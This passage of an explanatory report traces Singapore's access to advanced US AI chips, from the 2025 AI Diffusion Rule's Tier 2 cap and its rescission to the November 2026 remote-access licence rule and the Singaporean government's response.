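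The cap could have been a serious constraint or hardly any, depending largely on whether BIS approved applications from a few American hyperscalers. Without approval, they would have competed with Singaporean companies for the same 50,000 chips. If BIS had approved them, the cap would have applied mainly to local buyers that needed more than about 1,700 H100s a year and had no VEU status of their own.

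### Gan's call with Lutnick

In April the government began to link compliance more openly with access. In their joint advisory that month, which was mostly a warning to traders, Singapore Customs and the trade ministry ended by promising to support continued access to leading technology "for legitimate companies operating here". By then Singapore also faced a 10 per cent US tariff on its exports, which took effect on 5 April although a 2004 free trade agreement exempted most trade between the two countries. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong, who was also the trade minister, ruled out retaliation.

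Gan spoke to the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, about the tariffs on 15 April, and to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 25 April. The second call mattered more for chips because BIS is part of Lutnick's department. Gan's first account of it, in a LinkedIn post the next day, was about trade. He called the conversation "productive" but said the United States was not prepared to lower the 10 per cent tariff, as The Straits Times' *US not ready to lower tariff on imports from Singapore* (2025) reported.

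Gan said more about chips in a transcript that his ministry published on 27 April. According to Lok and Kok (2025), in *Singapore negotiating for US concessions on pharmaceuticals, chips*, Lutnick had expressed concern about export controls on chips, "not just to Singapore, but generally". Gan had explained Singapore's own system and its cooperation with American officials "to the extent that our law permits". In the talks, Singapore wanted concessions for its pharmaceuticals, which make up more than a tenth of its exports to the United States, and continued access to high-end AI chips. Gan said there had been progress on both, but it was "not a done deal yet".

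Bloomberg's *Singapore seeks drug concessions in US tariff talks, ST says* (2025) gave a more positive account, also based on what Gan had told local media. It reported that Lutnick was satisfied with how Singapore managed its controls, was prepared to work with it to maintain access, and wanted to explore curbs that would make sure chips reached authorised users. The two reports are compatible, since Lutnick could have been worried about diversion in general and content with Singapore's system. But both depend on Gan, who had an interest in showing that the talks were going well because a general election in which the tariffs were a major issue was a week away.

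It is also unclear how much Gan offered in return. The Diplomat reported an assurance that the government would act against companies that used their presence in Singapore to undermine other countries' controls. In Lok and Kok's report, Gan said only that Singapore did not condone such companies. He did not promise to enforce American rules in either version, and the reference to what Singapore's law permits suggests that Tan's February position still held.

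Gan said the US was willing to keep working with Singapore on access. He did not report a change of tier, a larger cap or any commitment on VEU applications, and the tariff did not change. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Three days later, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Trade and Industry* (2025), Gan told reporters that he had met the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who had encouraged Singapore to keep talking to Greer's office and the Commerce Department. The two sides were still exploring options, and Gan did not mention chips.

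## What happened to Singapore's position after the rule was rescinded?

For eighteen months after May 2025, Singapore's Tier 2 cap remained in the US regulations, but BIS did not enforce it. In November 2026 BIS removed the tiers and, in the same rule, began to require a licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore and four other countries. It exempted American companies, so the new requirement applied mainly to firms from Singapore and third countries. Singapore still declined to enforce American controls itself, but it offered Washington more practical help than it had in February 2025.

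### A rule that BIS did not enforce

The Commerce Department announced the rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told its staff not to enforce them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. BIS promised a replacement but did not settle what it would contain.

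BIS could remove the tiers only by publishing another regulation, so the announcement did not repeal anything. Commerce described its action inconsistently, writing on its website that it had "announced" a rescission but in a PDF dated one day earlier that it had "initiated" one.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, whether the announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. GAO found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May, that Commerce had only planned the rescission and that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect". However, it considered the blanket policy of non-enforcement to be final, and therefore a rule that Commerce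 had to submit. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion.

GAO's decision made little practical difference to most buyers in Singapore. It did not oblige BIS to enforce the tiers, and in the meantime an ordinary Singaporean company could buy chips as it had before 2025, without a licence or a national limit. But companies could not know how long this would last, which mattered to anyone planning a data centre that would take years to build.

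Companies with Chinese parents were in a different position, because since November 2023 BIS had required a licence for sales to them wherever they operated. For the most powerful class of chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into the same section as its new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters asked whether the older one had lapsed too.

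In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that it had not. A supplier therefore still needed a licence to sell the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS added that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following its rules did not have to stop using chips they already had.

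### Talks without a settlement

In the year after the announcement, most known dealings between Singapore and the United States over chips concerned enforcement, including the BIS inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025 and the Singapore police's requests to the United States for evidence.

In December 2025 Singapore also signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a US-led statement on cooperation on AI and semiconductor supply chains. Signing did not exempt Singapore from the licence requirement that BIS imposed eleven months later.

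On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Commerce was easing export controls for the United Arab Emirates, another former Tier 2 country. After the tiers ended, a government could therefore do better or worse than its neighbours depending on its own relations with Washington, and by the end of the year Singapore had done worse than most.

### The licence requirement of November 2026

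The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the remote access rule on 16 November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which had also directed BIS to issue it. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.

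The rule took effect when it appeared in the *Federal Register* on 19 November. Like its predecessor, it was an interim final rule, and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027. BIS also allowed a conditional 30-day grace period for some shipments already in transit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries. The stated reason is that the five "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", though elsewhere it calls the risk "unacceptable", a stronger claim. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

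BIS had now named Singapore as one of five places from which chips were especially likely to be diverted. This singled Singapore out more than Tier 2 had, because in January 2025 BIS had put it in a group of about 150 countries without identifying a concern about any of them. The Philippines, which had also been in Tier 2, was not among the five.

The licence requirement does not apply to chips destined for companies that are based in the United States or have an ultimate parent there, provided the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without applying to BIS for a licence under this part of the rule, but a Singaporean competitor cannot.

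The requirement also affects trade inside Singapore. Singaporean companies must get a licence from BIS before reselling the chips, whether to a local customer or to one in the other four countries, according to *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* (Debets, 2026). Buyers must also tell their suppliers in detail where the chips will end up and who will use their computing power, and they may not have this information readily available.

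### Data centres with Chinese customers

BIS also closed a gap that let Chinese companies rent time in foreign data centres on advanced chips they could not buy. BIS had issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reported that such rentals were legal until the new rule, even for customers as large as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. BIS may not entirely agree, as Morrison Foerster notes that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the past legal status of these arrangements.

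A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or owned by a parent there. BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP, the measure of chip performance it had used for the Tier 2 cap:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is less than half of the 1,699 H100s a year that a single Singaporean buyer could have received under the AI Diffusion Rule without a licence. At CSIS's estimate of $25,000 each, the chips would cost about $19 million. A developer could do useful work with them, but training the largest models takes many thousands of chips.

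The threshold applies to the total at one data centre or across "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads over a network as a single system. If an operator rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies in Singapore and another 300 across the border in Johor, neither site exceeds the threshold alone. But if the two sites are linked, the total is 800 H100s, or about 12.7 million TPP, and the operator needs a licence.

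BIS will consider these applications case by case. It also requires a licence if a data centre begins to serve Chinese companies on this scale after the chips arrive. Operators that were already doing so before 19 November have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from that date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Early reports in Singapore wrongly described the 90 days as a delay before the whole rule took effect.

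Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership by people or companies in the restricted countries. A Singaporean operator can therefore no longer rely on a customer's local registration, because use by a subsidiary of a Chinese group counts towards the threshold. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

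The exemption for American companies lets an American operator in Singapore receive chips without a licence, but the operator still needs one if it will provide more than the threshold to Chinese customers.

### How the new rule compares with Tier 2

The new rule formally ended the national caps and removed the control on AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS kept the licence exception for companies that manufacture or warehouse the chips.

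| | Tier 2 under the AI Diffusion Rule | Remote access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Sellers to Singapore, for orders above about 1,700 H100s per buyer a year, unless the buyer had VEU status | Sellers and resellers of advanced chips to or within Singapore; also suppliers to data centres serving Chinese companies above the threshold |
| Is there a national cap? | About 50,000 H100s over 2025–2027 | None in BIS's summary of the rule |
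| Who is exempt | Small buyers, approved VEUs, and some manufacturers and warehouses | Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, subject to reporting; recommender systems are exempt from the data-centre control |
| What a government can negotiate | Up to double the cap in return for security assurances, and arrangements to support national VEUs | No set terms in BIS's summary; Singapore is seeking "trusted access" |

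The new rule has no cap, but it is not necessarily looser. Under Tier 2, BIS would have presumed approval for licences until Singapore reached its limit. The five countries in the summary of the new rule get no such presumption. Singapore could receive far more than 50,000 H100s over three years if BIS approves most applications, but local companies could receive fewer chips than the old cap allowed if it refuses most of them.

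Small buyers have probably lost the most. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Singaporean start-up could have obtained 100 H100s by certifying that it was within the annual limit, but its supplier now needs a licence. A cloud company based in Japan or Germany is also worse off in one respect. It could have applied for universal VEU status and built in Singapore under that approval, but the new exemption is only for American companies.

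American cloud companies have gained. Under Tier 2 they would have needed BIS to approve them as VEUs, and could then have placed no more than 7 per cent of their computing power in Singapore. They now need only satisfy the reporting requirements. If Tan See Leng was right in February 2025 that American hyperscalers accounted for most of the industry's demand in Singapore, most of that demand is exempt. Singapore's VEU plan aimed mainly to secure access for those companies, and Washington has now granted it without the VEU applications that Singapore had planned to support. The new rule causes difficulty for the other part of the plan, access for local companies with large computing needs.

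Governments also have less to bargain with. BIS no longer offers to double a country's cap. Instead, it says countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, further licence requirements, a lower status in the US export control system, or sanctions on companies involved. Singapore can still negotiate, but without knowing what would be enough to get off the list.

### Singapore's reply

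The trade ministry, by then called the Ministry of Energy, Trade and Industry (METI), responded within hours in a joint statement with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The ministries were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and discussing its scope with US authorities. Garekar reported that they were also exploring how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies".

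Singapore's officials did not directly dispute the claim that Singapore posed a high risk of diversion. According to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), they described Singapore as a trusted business hub with a strong rule of law and said they did not "condone" companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws, including export controls. They said they would act against "those who flout our laws", which committed them to enforcing Singapore's laws but not America's.

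Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, was blunter, saying that Thailand did not want to be a hub for sending these goods from the United States to China and would scrutinise data centres more closely (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the likely effects.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, was in the United States when BIS released the rule. At an event in San Francisco, she said that people should look at the whole relationship between the two countries, "not just one part of it, at one point in time". *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that she was encouraged by the continued expansion of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Singapore. Their expansion is good news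 for Singapore's AI industry but weak evidence about the rule's effects, because all three companies have American headquarters or an American parent and so qualify for the exemption.

On 17 November Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported that they discussed the need for clear and consistent rules for legitimate trade and agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology. They did not announce an exemption, a faster licensing process or a date for removing Singapore from the list. Kessler may have had limited ability to offer any of these, since other parts of the administration had written the rule.

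Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made the most specific offer on the same day, after a regional summit in Manila. He said that if the United States had concerns about how companies in Singapore were using chips, the government could facilitate checks by American authorities, as it had at Megaspeed in June 2025. Tham reported that Wong was more concerned about chips used in Singapore than about those sold through it. Wong said the new rule would have "some impact" on what he called transshipment, but added, "I think we can manage that impact".

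Wong was probably right that this trade matters less to Singapore's own AI industry. But much of it is only billed in Singapore, so the new requirement, which BIS based on where chips go, may not affect it. Servers that physically pass through Singapore to Malaysia or another listed country are more exposed.

### What changed from February 2025

Singapore's legal position on unilateral controls was the same as in February 2025. The promise of continued access for "legitimate companies operating here" had already appeared in the April 2025 advisory in almost the same words.

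However, ministers now described their aim differently. In February 2025 Tan wanted "adequate access to AI compute", which mainly concerns how many chips Singapore could get. The later phrase, "trusted access", puts more emphasis on who receives them and how Washington can be confident about it. This suited the new rule, under which the main obstacle was suspicion of diversion rather than a national quota. Ministers could also no longer tell Parliament that Singapore was "in good company" with some 150 countries.

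Singapore's offer of help had also become more concrete. In February 2025 ministers said that Singapore Customs would assist foreign investigators where appropriate and allowed by law. By November 2026 the prime minister was publicly inviting American checks on companies in Singapore. The June 2025 inspection shows that such cooperation had begun well before the new rule, so the change was partly that Singapore had become more willing to publicize it.

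Washington increased the pressure a week later, on 23 November, when the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist (*Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, AsiaOne, 2026). The department also listed six related companies (*S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, Wong Pei Ting, Straits Times, 2026).

The next day, in Canberra, Lawrence Wong said, "We do not enforce America's export controls," but added that Singapore did not want companies to use it to get around them. CNA's *Nvidia chip investigations* (2026) described a planned mechanism through which Singapore would help the United States enforce its controls. The distinction between helping and enforcing is legally important because Singapore would not have to make American export rules part of its own law, though it may matter less to a company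 facing an inspection.

By early December the rule was already disrupting trade. According to Debets, shipments were stalling while companies worked out what documents they needed, even for goods that neither came from nor went to the United States. Nvidia and other suppliers had reportedly paused or reduced deliveries to Singapore, though the government noted that those reports were unconfirmed. Debets argued that companies could benefit by improving their compliance early and becoming known as trusted traders. This may help them against slower competitors in Singapore, but they would still need a licence for chips that an American company nearby could receive without one.
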